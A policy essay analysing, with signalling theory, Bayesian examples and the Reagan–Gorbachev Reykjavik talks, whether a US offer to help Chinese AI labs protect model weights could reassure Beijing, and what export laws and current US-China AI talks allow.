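Any state can say that it means no harm, so saying it proves nothing. Work on how a state could prove its intentions usually starts from *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000). In Kydd's theory, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate than exploit the other side's cooperation, and an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference. Each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's. Kydd showed that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take greater risks to achieve cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A reassuring gesture has to be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state, but not so risky that a trustworthy state won't make it.

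Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men without waiting for NATO to do the same. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those men, so the announcement was more convincing than a speech about peace. In the 1990s another political scientist, Charles Glaser, similarly argued that a state could show benign motives by accepting arms control or choosing defensive forces, because a greedy state would give up more by doing so.

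In international relations, offensive realists doubt that such gestures can do much, because they argue that states have to assume the worst about each other. Their critics reply that a benign state can always find a gesture that gives up enough to convince the other side without putting itself in too much danger. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's theory with laboratory games and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But players lose little by trusting the wrong partner in a laboratory, while a government could lose a war, so the experiments are better evidence that such gestures can work than that they would work between nuclear powers.

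An offer should reassure Beijing only if an America that mainly fears theft is more likely to make one than an America seeking dominance. As an example with invented numbers, suppose officials in Beijing think there is a 60% chance that the United States is seeking dominance and a 40% chance that it mainly fears theft. Suppose also that the United States would offer help with probability 0.1 if it sought dominance and 0.5 if it feared theft. In 100 such cases, it would make 6 offers in the 60 where it sought dominance and 20 in the 40 where it feared theft. Only 6 of the 26 offers would come from an America seeking dominance, so an offer should lower Beijing's estimate of that chance from 60% to about 23%.

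The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Beijing starts at 60% in every row of this table:

| Chance of an offer if America fears theft | Chance of an offer if America seeks dominance | Beijing's belief in dominance after an offer | Its belief if no offer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 55% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 64% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 23% | 62% |

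The first and last rows give the same result after an offer because, in both, an America that fears theft is five times as likely to make one as an America that seeks dominance. An offer that Washington would hardly ever make can be as informative as one it would make half the time. In the fourth row, an offer adds to suspicion because an America that seeks dominance has more reason to make it. In the other rows, making no offer adds to suspicion or leaves it unchanged, but it can add to suspicion only if Beijing was expecting an offer. Few Americans have proposed one, so Chinese officials can hardly infer much from its absence.

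### What a dominance-seeker would give up

The argument depends on how reluctant a dominance-seeking America would be to make the offer. Well-guarded Chinese laboratories would be harder for American agencies to sabotage, mainly if the help went beyond SL3, but Washington has little need to steal weaker models.

The American lead comes largely from computing power, which weight protection does not affect. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. The United States could teach every Chinese laboratory to guard its weights perfectly and still train larger models the following year. A government that wanted dominance could therefore make the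 offer, keep its chips and money, and lose very little.

A dominance-seeker might even gain by offering help. Its advisers would learn how Chinese laboratories work by visiting them. Some strict security measures would also slow a rival's research. Chinese developers that came to value secrecy might publish fewer models, which would please the American companies that compete with them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at a price far below that of comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A Chinese official who considered all this might conclude that a dominance-seeker was more likely than anyone else to offer help. Suspicion of backdoors in American equipment would reinforce that conclusion.

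For advice up to SL3, 0.4 is a more plausible figure than 0.1 for the dominance-seeker, so the offer would barely change Beijing's mind. Help towards SL5 would tell Beijing more, because it would make it harder for America to watch and disrupt Chinese projects. An America that feared theft would also hesitate to give up that ability, but it would want it only to stop dangerous projects. A dominance-seeker should be more reluctant, though nobody can say by how much, because it would want to be able to stop any project that threatened its lead. Any American government would be less likely to offer help towards SL5 than advice up to SL3, even though the offer would tell Beijing more.

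### Wanting safety and a lead at the same time

The United States can easily want both to prevent theft and to gain dominance, and protecting weights serves both purposes. The example assumes that it has only one of these motives.

American arguments about Chinese AI often combine the two, as the Cipher Brief article on unreleased models did. The Just Security article on distillation warns that copied models may lose their safety restrictions and reach criminals or the Chinese army, and that copying erodes the economic foundation of American leadership. A Chinese official who hears both complaints cannot tell which matters more.

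An offer would reveal less about a government with mixed motives. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington cares only about theft, a 20% chance that it cares only about its lead, and a 60% chance that it cares about both. Suppose also that Washington would make the offer with a probability of 50% in the first case, 10% in the second and 40% in the third. After an offer, Beijing should lower the chance that Washington cares only about its lead from 20% to about 6%. But it should lower the chance that Washington cares about its lead at all only from 80% to about 72%.

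The offer could therefore show that American fear of theft is real, but it could show little about whether the United States also wants to stay ahead. A Chinese official could accept that American laboratories fear criminals and still expect Washington to use its lead. Chinese officials are unlikely to find mixed motives strange, since their own draft controls on exporting strong models would both guard against danger and preserve an advantage.

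### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan once made a much larger offer to the Soviet Union. In 1983 he announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, some of them based in space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first from behind such a shield and escape retaliation, so Reagan offered to share it with them. He made the offer at the Geneva summit in 1985, where Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. He tried again at Reykjavik, in Iceland, in October 1986.

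On the first afternoon at Reykjavik, Reagan said the United States would sign a treaty committing itself to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think the President knew what the project contained.

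The next morning, Reagan explained that the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", because a technology everyone had would threaten no one. This closely resembles the argument for helping a rival guard its model weights. Gorbachev did not refute it, but he doubted that the Americans would deliver. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, Reagan also admitted that it would do no good to tell Gorbachev he was wrong about American motives, since Gorbachev would have only his word for it.

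The talks broke down that evening over whether the United States would confine its tests of SDI to laboratories for ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Gorbachev then told reporters that the American government was trying to use SDI to achieve military superiority. He was still saying this after two offers to share the system.

Gorbachev had several reasons not to believe the offer. Reagan was promising technology that did not exist yet, so he gave up nothing by promising it. A later president would have to keep the promise, and Gorbachev evidently doubted that even Reagan could speak for the people running the programme. Reagan also wanted the Soviets to stop objecting to SDI in return, and a president seeking dominance would have had good reason to make the same offer. In the terms of the worked example, Gorbachev thought the two kinds of America were about equally likely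 to make the offer, and he was probably right, even if Reagan was sincere.

Reagan also said that after the Second World War, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could have dictated to the whole world, it had offered to put them under international control. Gorbachev moved on to his next question. He was judging the United States by its current trade policy, which he could check for himself.

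Help with weight protection could avoid some of these difficulties. Much of it already exists, and an American expert could deliver it in a week. The recipient would be securing its own models, so Washington would not need to ask it to accept anything in return. When Americans publicised the coded lock in the early 1960s, Moscow had the information itself and did not have to trust a promise. If Washington wanted to be believed, it would do better to deliver a small amount of help before announcing a larger offer.

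Gorbachev's complaint about milk factories would still apply, though less forcefully. In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its rules so that Chinese companies could apply case by case to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The H200 is much more sensitive than dairy equipment, so a Chinese official could not say that America refuses to share any valuable technology. But Washington can easily withdraw a licence, and it has since tightened other chip rules.

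### What else Beijing sees

Chinese officials would judge an offer alongside other US actions on AI. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026 it announced tighter limits, two days before an Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen where Trump was due to see Xi Jinping. New controls targeted smugglers and stopped Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in other countries' data centres. China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" in December, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), which adds that the latest restrictions had reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models.

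American supporters of chip controls have said plainly that they want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified to Congress that the lack of advanced chips was the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI. Officials in Beijing can learn the motive from such statements. The controls alone do not prove that the United States wants dominance, because it might impose the same ones if it feared only Chinese military AI.

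The administration's language is similar. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September Trump agreed with Xi on a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents. But he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Gorbachev paid attention to such language from Reagan. At Reykjavik he complained that the President had recently stood by an old speech that, as Gorbachev described it, called for a crusade against socialism.

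Some American actions suggest the opposite. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) In the same week Trump said he was proud to be the world leader in superintelligence. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wants both to cooperate on some dangers and to win the race.

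The worked example shows how quickly such evidence might cancel the effect of a good offer. Suppose the offer has lowered Beijing's estimate of the probability that America seeks dominance from 60% to 23%. Washington then announces a chip control that a government seeking dominance would be twice as likely to impose as one that only feared theft. Beijing's estimate should rise to about 38%, and a second, unrelated measure of the same kind would raise it to 55%. No one knows the real figures, but even if a well-meaning government is five times as likely to make the offer, a few months of ordinary trade policy can cancel its effect.

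### The quarrel over distillation

A dispute over what counts as theft would also complicate an offer to help prevent it. In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported large efforts to copy the abilities of their models by distillation. Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 23 April the White House science office responded with a memo promising to help American developers share information and detect such copying. The office also promised to work with industry to hold offenders to account, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

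American officials went further in the summer. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, they accused it of illegally training the model on output from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have had much effect on the model. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had not read the reports, but attributed China's progress to its own efforts and called on both countries to cooperate more (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*,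 2026).

The insults reflect a real disagreement about distillation. The practice is legal and common in many countries, and Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* found Chinese documents showing that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no commitments.

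This makes the intended message of an offer harder to deliver. Americans may say that weight protection is meant to stop theft, not to hold China back, but Washington also uses the word "theft" for a practice Beijing regards as ordinary engineering. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which would gain from the help, were among the six firms accused in the September advisory. Their engineers might wonder whether Americans who had just accused them of theft really wanted to protect them from it.

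Critics in the United States also question the motives behind some of these measures. Just Security's article on regulating Chinese models argues that treating Chinese open-weight models as too risky and American ones as safe would use safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism". Washington also told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called that an abuse of national security in October, according to *Ministarstvo trgovine*, a report from the Montenegrin news site Mondo.

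The United States and China have not agreed in public even about theft in the ordinary sense. In January a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. A judge later dismissed the separate charges of economic espionage and sentenced him to twelve months in prison. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to him, and China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements had nothing to do with "so-called" stealing, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Spokesmen would probably have said the same whatever the evidence, so the private talks in Chengdu, where Chinese officials distinguished theft from distillation, are a better guide to what an American offer could build on.

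An offer would therefore need to be narrow. If it covered break-ins, dishonest employees and stolen files, and left distillation to other negotiations, the Americans could make it without settling who was right about Moonshot. Chinese officials could still connect the offer to distillation, but the Americans would not have to.

### If a company made the offer

An American AI company could make the offer instead of the government. Its engineers know more about protecting weights than most officials do, and an offer from one laboratory to another would look less like diplomacy. The company could show that it worries about criminals getting hold of a strong model, whoever built it, but it could not promise that American intelligence agencies will stay out of the Chinese laboratory's computers or that Washington will sell China more chips.

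Chinese officials may not see much difference between an American company and its government. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev complained that Americans saw hardly any Soviet films, although half the foreign films in Soviet cinemas were American. Reagan said his government could not tell private theatres what to show, and Gorbachev thought he was avoiding the question. Chinese officials, who can summon their own country's companies to a meeting, may be just as doubtful that Washington cannot direct American companies. American officials also tend to see little difference between Chinese firms and their government, sometimes with better reason.

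If Beijing does assume that Washington stands behind the company, it will treat the company's offer as evidence about Washington, whether or not that is justified. Beijing would have better reason to draw conclusions from Washington's decision to allow the help, since a government bent on dominance would probably stop an American laboratory from helping a Chinese one. Permission would still be weaker evidence than an offer from the government itself, because officials can allow the help without caring much about it and can blame the company if it goes wrong.

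Companies might also make a government's words more believable. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, models two leaders who must each show that they will not cheat on an agreement. If companies under strong competition make expensive changes because they expect cooperation, well-meaning leaders can reveal their intentions simply by announcing that they will cooperate. A plausible explanation is that a leader who was lying would leave those companies with losses and would have to answer to them. If American manufacturers redesigned security products to fit a standard agreed with China, for example, a president who abandoned the agreement would anger firms that had spent money relying on his word. At present no such firms exist. Chipmakers have invested a good deal in the hope of selling to China, but that investment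 would not persuade Beijing that Washington had any particular view about theft.

Which company made the offer would matter too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have the most to teach, and all three have publicly reported attempts to distil their models. In July, 179 AI companies wrote to the administration to oppose restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models, but wanted measures to stop distillation by companies in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". A Chinese reader might well take that to mean Anthropic wants to protect a lead. Signing the letter doesn't prove goodwill either, because many American firms build their products on Chinese models and so have a commercial reason to oppose restrictions. A specialist security group with no model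 to sell would arouse less suspicion, though it would have less to teach.

### Paying for the offer at home

An American president who offered to help Chinese laboratories would face criticism, and an offer is usually more believable when it harms the person making it. But the criticism makes the offer more believable only if it deters a president who seeks dominance more than one who fears theft. Suppose the prospect of a fight in Congress lowers the dominance-seeker's chance of making the offer from 0.4 to 0.05, and the other president's from 0.5 to 0.3. An offer would then reduce Beijing's estimate that the president seeks dominance from 60% to 20%, compared with 55% if the offer carried no political risk. If the fight lowered both presidents' chances by the same proportion, offers would become rarer but no more convincing.

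The political fight over an offer may deter American leaders who seek dominance more than it deters others. They expect less benefit from safer Chinese laboratories, so less political damage would be enough to put them off. They are also more likely to depend on voters and legislators who want to beat China. But Beijing would have to understand American politics well enough to see this, and believe that the criticism was real, not staged.

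Reagan's experience shows how not to use the argument. In the last session at Reykjavik he told Gorbachev that nobody in the Soviet Union could criticise its leader without going to prison, whereas he had many influential critics. He said accepting limits on testing would "definitely hurt me badly at home", and asked Gorbachev to drop the demand as a favour. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, which first appeared in a Russian journal, shows that Gorbachev refused. He said he could have understood a favour for American farmers who wanted to sell more grain, but not one that let the United States test weapons in space. He also thought the political risk was exaggerated, because a historic agreement would leave Reagan's critics afraid to open their mouths.

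Reagan cited the political attacks he would face as a reason to refuse a concession, which anyone can do. If he had accepted limits on SDI and then suffered those attacks, Gorbachev would have had evidence that the President valued an agreement more than SDI. By refusing, he gave Gorbachev some evidence of the opposite. Similarly, an American official who told Beijing that Congress would never allow help with weight protection might be telling the truth, but Chinese officials would learn nothing reassuring from it.

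Public criticism also works against the offer. The president's opponents would argue that the United States should not help a rival it is trying to beat, and Chinese officials would read these arguments. They might come to think better of the president but worse of the country, which will have another president within a few years. The uproar over the Cox Report showed Chinese scientists that American politicians could turn on a programme their own government had approved. A quiet offer would avoid the uproar, but it would remove the political damage to the president that was supposed to make the offer believable.

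## Legal limits and open channels for an offer to China

American engineers could give a Chinese laboratory a fair amount of advice on guarding its weights without asking their government. The law gets stricter as the help becomes more hands-on. It does not restrict published documents, but it restricts some private conversations and requires licences for the most advanced hardware. Since September 2026 the two governments have also had an official dialogue on AI, but the agenda American officials have described does not mention model theft.

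### What the export rules restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means the know-how someone needs to develop, make or use a product. An engineer can export it by explaining it to a Chinese colleague, even if both are in California. A tour of a server room can also be an export if it reveals enough of this know-how.

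The regulations do not apply to unclassified information that is public, such as a document on an open website or a talk at a conference anyone may attend. An American can therefore send a Chinese laboratory RAND's list of protective measures or the draft SL5 standard, but the regulations may apply to anything unpublished that the sender adds.

Even then, most security advice would probably not need a licence, because rules about who may open a file have little to do with making or running any product that BIS controls. But unpublished know-how for building strong encryption usually needs a licence for China, and technology for developing intrusion software, the programs attackers use to get into computers, can need one too. The intrusion software control has exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, so an adviser could tell a laboratory about a vulnerability in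 its systems but would have to be more careful about teaching its staff to build an attack that exploits it.

The law restricts who may receive help as well as what may be shared. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which Americans may not send most controlled items, even ordinary ones, without a licence. It added Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu, in January 2025, and its policy is normally to refuse licences for the company. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was one of the better candidates for American help in the weeks before the company published its weights, but as long as Z.ai stays on the list, an American could offer it little beyond public documents. A separate rule bars Americans from supporting Chinese military intelligence without a licence, even if no controlled item is transferred, so an adviser would have to find out who else uses a laboratory's models, which the laboratory might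 not be free to disclose.

BIS can also change the legal position quickly. Its November 2026 rule on chips lets it notify a single company that it needs a licence to send specified items to a particular customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American company that lawfully began helping a Chinese one could receive such a notice a month later if the help involved hardware or software.

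### Weights, chips and bomb designs

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created an export control on weights themselves. It covered what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", mainly closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The control never had much practical effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing it. BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's draft export rules of October 2026 include the same 10²⁶ threshold.

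The control would not have prevented an American from giving security advice, because advice does not transfer weights. If Beijing adopts its draft now that the control is gone, China will have an export control written for model weights and the United States will not. Chinese officials would be wrong to see the removal as a friendly gesture. According to Morrison Foerster, the administration abandoned the 2025 rule amid protests from industry and allied governments, and the same November rule tightened Chinese access to chips.

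By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it until the government decides to release it. In 1979 government lawyers persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified material. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An official who wanted to share coded locks with Pakistan needed an exception in the Act, and there wasn't one, whereas someone who wants to explain access controls to DeepSeek only has to check that no rule forbids it.

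Rules on sharing equipment are stricter for AI than they were for nuclear security. The Pentagon could buy fencing, sensors and computers for 42 Russian warhead sites because the equipment was of little use for building a bomb. The most secure AI chips are also the best for training models, so Washington restricts them regardless of their intended use.

### Four forms an offer could take

The table runs from the least demanding form of help to the most demanding.

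| Form of offer | Main legal obstacle | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing guidance | None, if nothing in it is classified | The 1961 magazine article on coded locks that the Pentagon helped to prepare |
| Agreeing common standards | Unpublished drafts that reach a company on the Entity List | The open competition for a new encryption standard, 1997 to 2000 |
| Expert exchanges and exercises | Unpublished technology that comes up in conversation | Stanford's tabletop exercises with Chinese nuclear experts |
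| Joint engineering or supplied equipment | Licences for advanced chips, servers and some encryption technology | The warhead monitoring system that American and Russian engineers tested near St Petersburg |

**Publishing guidance** is legally simple, and Americans already do it. Officials could add a Chinese translation, or a statement that they want Chinese laboratories to use the advice. Either would take almost no effort, so it would be weak evidence of American motives. But the guidance would reach every laboratory, including those on the Entity List.

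A good model for **common standards** is the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 the American standards agency NIST set out to replace the government's ageing cipher. Many cryptographers doubted that NIST was independent of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, and the US government had restricted exports of products that used the old cipher at full strength. NIST therefore ran the whole contest in public. Teams from 12 countries submitted 15 designs and defended them before about 200 cryptographers, and outsiders found successful attacks on five. In October 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and let anyone use it free of charge. Companies around the world adopted it, and they did not have to trust NIST, because anyone could try to break the cipher and publish the result.

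The NSA soon gave people a reason to be less trusting by pressing standards bodies to adopt Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption keys depend. It used two fixed points, supplied by the NSA, on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between the points could predict the supposedly random output and decrypt messages. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted Dual EC in 2005, and NIST did in 2006. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened an existing suspicion that the NSA had built in a backdoor. A backdoor that one government plants can also serve someone else. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks disclosed that an intruder had tampered with its products, apparently by replacing one of the points.

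In 2003 China ordered manufacturers of wireless equipment to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard based on an unpublished cipher. Foreign companies would have had to work with a small group of approved Chinese firms to get the cipher. The United States objected, China shelved the order in 2004, and ISO's members later voted the standard down. Each country has thus had reason to distrust a security standard that the other kept partly secret.

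A standard for protecting weights would need to follow the AES example closely, with public drafts, open attempts to break the design and a published reason for every constant. It could cover how a key-storage module communicates with a chip, or what an outside inspector needs to check. But the AES contest is an incomplete precedent, because no Chinese or Russian team entered and entrants did not have to reveal how they ran their laboratories.

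After BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, some American companies held back in technical standards committees where Huawei also sat, because they were unsure what they could lawfully say. In 2020 BIS let them share certain less sensitive technology there without a licence, and in 2022 it extended this to other listed organisations. The government evidently decided that silence in these committees harmed Americans more than it protected them. Of the possible forms of offer, standards work therefore gives an American engineer the best legal footing for working with a company such as Z.ai.

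**Expert exchanges and exercises** depend on keeping unpublished technology out of the discussion. The Stanford workshops did this by discussing the attacker's plans rather than the defender's equipment. An AI exercise could use a fictional laboratory where a criminal gang bribes an administrator. Organisers could publish the scenario beforehand, so that most of the discussion would cover public information. Chinese participants would also have legal worries, because their government's draft export rules cover training methods for the strongest models. An engineer explaining why a team needs direct access to the weights might have to describe some of those methods.

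**Joint engineering** would be subject to the chip rules, although a small project might fit within them. For example, American and Chinese engineers could test protection methods at a site in Singapore that held only an open-weight model. The November rule requires a licence for a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Holding a two-trillion-parameter model would take about 25 of those chips, around three per cent of the limit.

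WilmerHale explains that advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, and that the supplier must then report to BIS every month. A licence is also needed if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power. A small American-owned site where Chinese engineers were minority users might therefore be lawful without a licence. But the Americans would own every machine, which is the arrangement Chinese engineers would trust least.

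Using Chinese chips would not avoid the problem. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. An American engineer can read the Chinese research on protecting weights inside an Ascend chip, but would need legal advice before taking part in it. Supplying secure American chips to a laboratory in China looks harder still, and demand may be weak. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence.

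### Beginning with risk management

In its January 2025 commentary, RAND advised Americans to favour topics that reveal little technology, such as comparing the two countries' frameworks for managing AI risk, defining red lines that a model should not cross, and sharing lessons from running a safety institute. It also suggested that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. An exchange in which the Americans learn something would look less like aid, and Russian officials had come to resent being seen as recipients of charity.

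RAND does not list weight protection among these topics, but it does list "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Weight protection is one of the most common of these safeguards, so officials could discuss which abilities require SL3 protection without explaining how to build it. A laboratory that learned it needed better protection would still have to work out the engineering, though the public guidance might be enough to protect against criminals and insiders.

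RAND also argues for engaging early. An emergency, such as an accident with an autonomous weapon, might require American and Chinese specialists to cooperate quickly, and they will do it better if they already know each other. Even meetings that only repeat points of agreement could therefore be useful. The Chinese nuclear case gives the argument some support. The official laboratory programme collapsed in 1999, but Hecker and Hu Side could still talk frankly in 2004, and American and Chinese weapons scientists were meeting again at Stanford's workshops a decade later.

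However, five years of diplomatic talks on AI will not teach the two countries' security engineers to trust each other. RAND noted that China had no official equivalent of the American AI safety institute and suggested working with the Chinese organisations already doing similar work. The following month, several of those organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which gives American model testers an obvious counterpart. But the people who guard weights work inside companies, and an early start on weight protection would have to include them.

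### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

Officials came closest to addressing theft in May 2026. After Trump met Xi in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would discuss best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. He might have meant theft, open release or both. He also said Washington would apply "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. A Chinese official could agree with the aim but object to adopting practices the US had already set. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

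The White House announced that the September summit in Washington had produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. The Americans had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

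The Straits Times reported that Bessent described three agenda items on 10 November: methods of testing models before release, ways of keeping human judgement in command, and the incident channel. He did not mention models falling into the wrong hands. The emphasis on testing matches a May proposal by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the two countries begin with testing for extreme risks, including how best to organise "red teams". These groups try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find the weaknesses.

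Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump said afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

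China's account is shorter. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi asked Trump to cooperate in preventing "security risks associated with AI" and in keeping the technology under human control. This supports the general idea of human control but does not confirm Bessent's more specific claim about military operations. Xinhua used the term "AI", although the White House had announced in September that both sides would say "super intelligence". "Security risks" could include model theft, but Xinhua did not mention it.

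Protection against theft was therefore not on the public agenda by the end of November. The governments had discussed a different kind of theft in Chengdu in July, when the Americans complained about distillation. The officials who would have to raise the subject are also in an awkward position. Bessent leads the American side, and BIS (2026) described its November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" his department and the National Security Council.

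The existing items still leave some openings. Bessent's phrase from May is the most convenient, because the "nonstate actors" he named are mostly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, and Washington would lose little by helping China keep them out. A shared view on testing could lead to a discussion of which models need stronger protection. The incident channel could also cover the theft of a dangerous closed model, if the two sides agreed to count that as an incident. A government might hesitate to report such a theft, since the report would reveal that its security had failed and that the model existed.

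The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk of embarrassment in September 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the danger of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a detonation, and to maintain and improve its own safeguards against unauthorised use "as it deems necessary". Neither side had to show the other its locks or accept any help. In an AI version, each government would undertake to see that its developers guard their most dangerous models. This would need no export licence or American equipment, and it would give Chinese officials a reason to ask for advice, if they wanted any.
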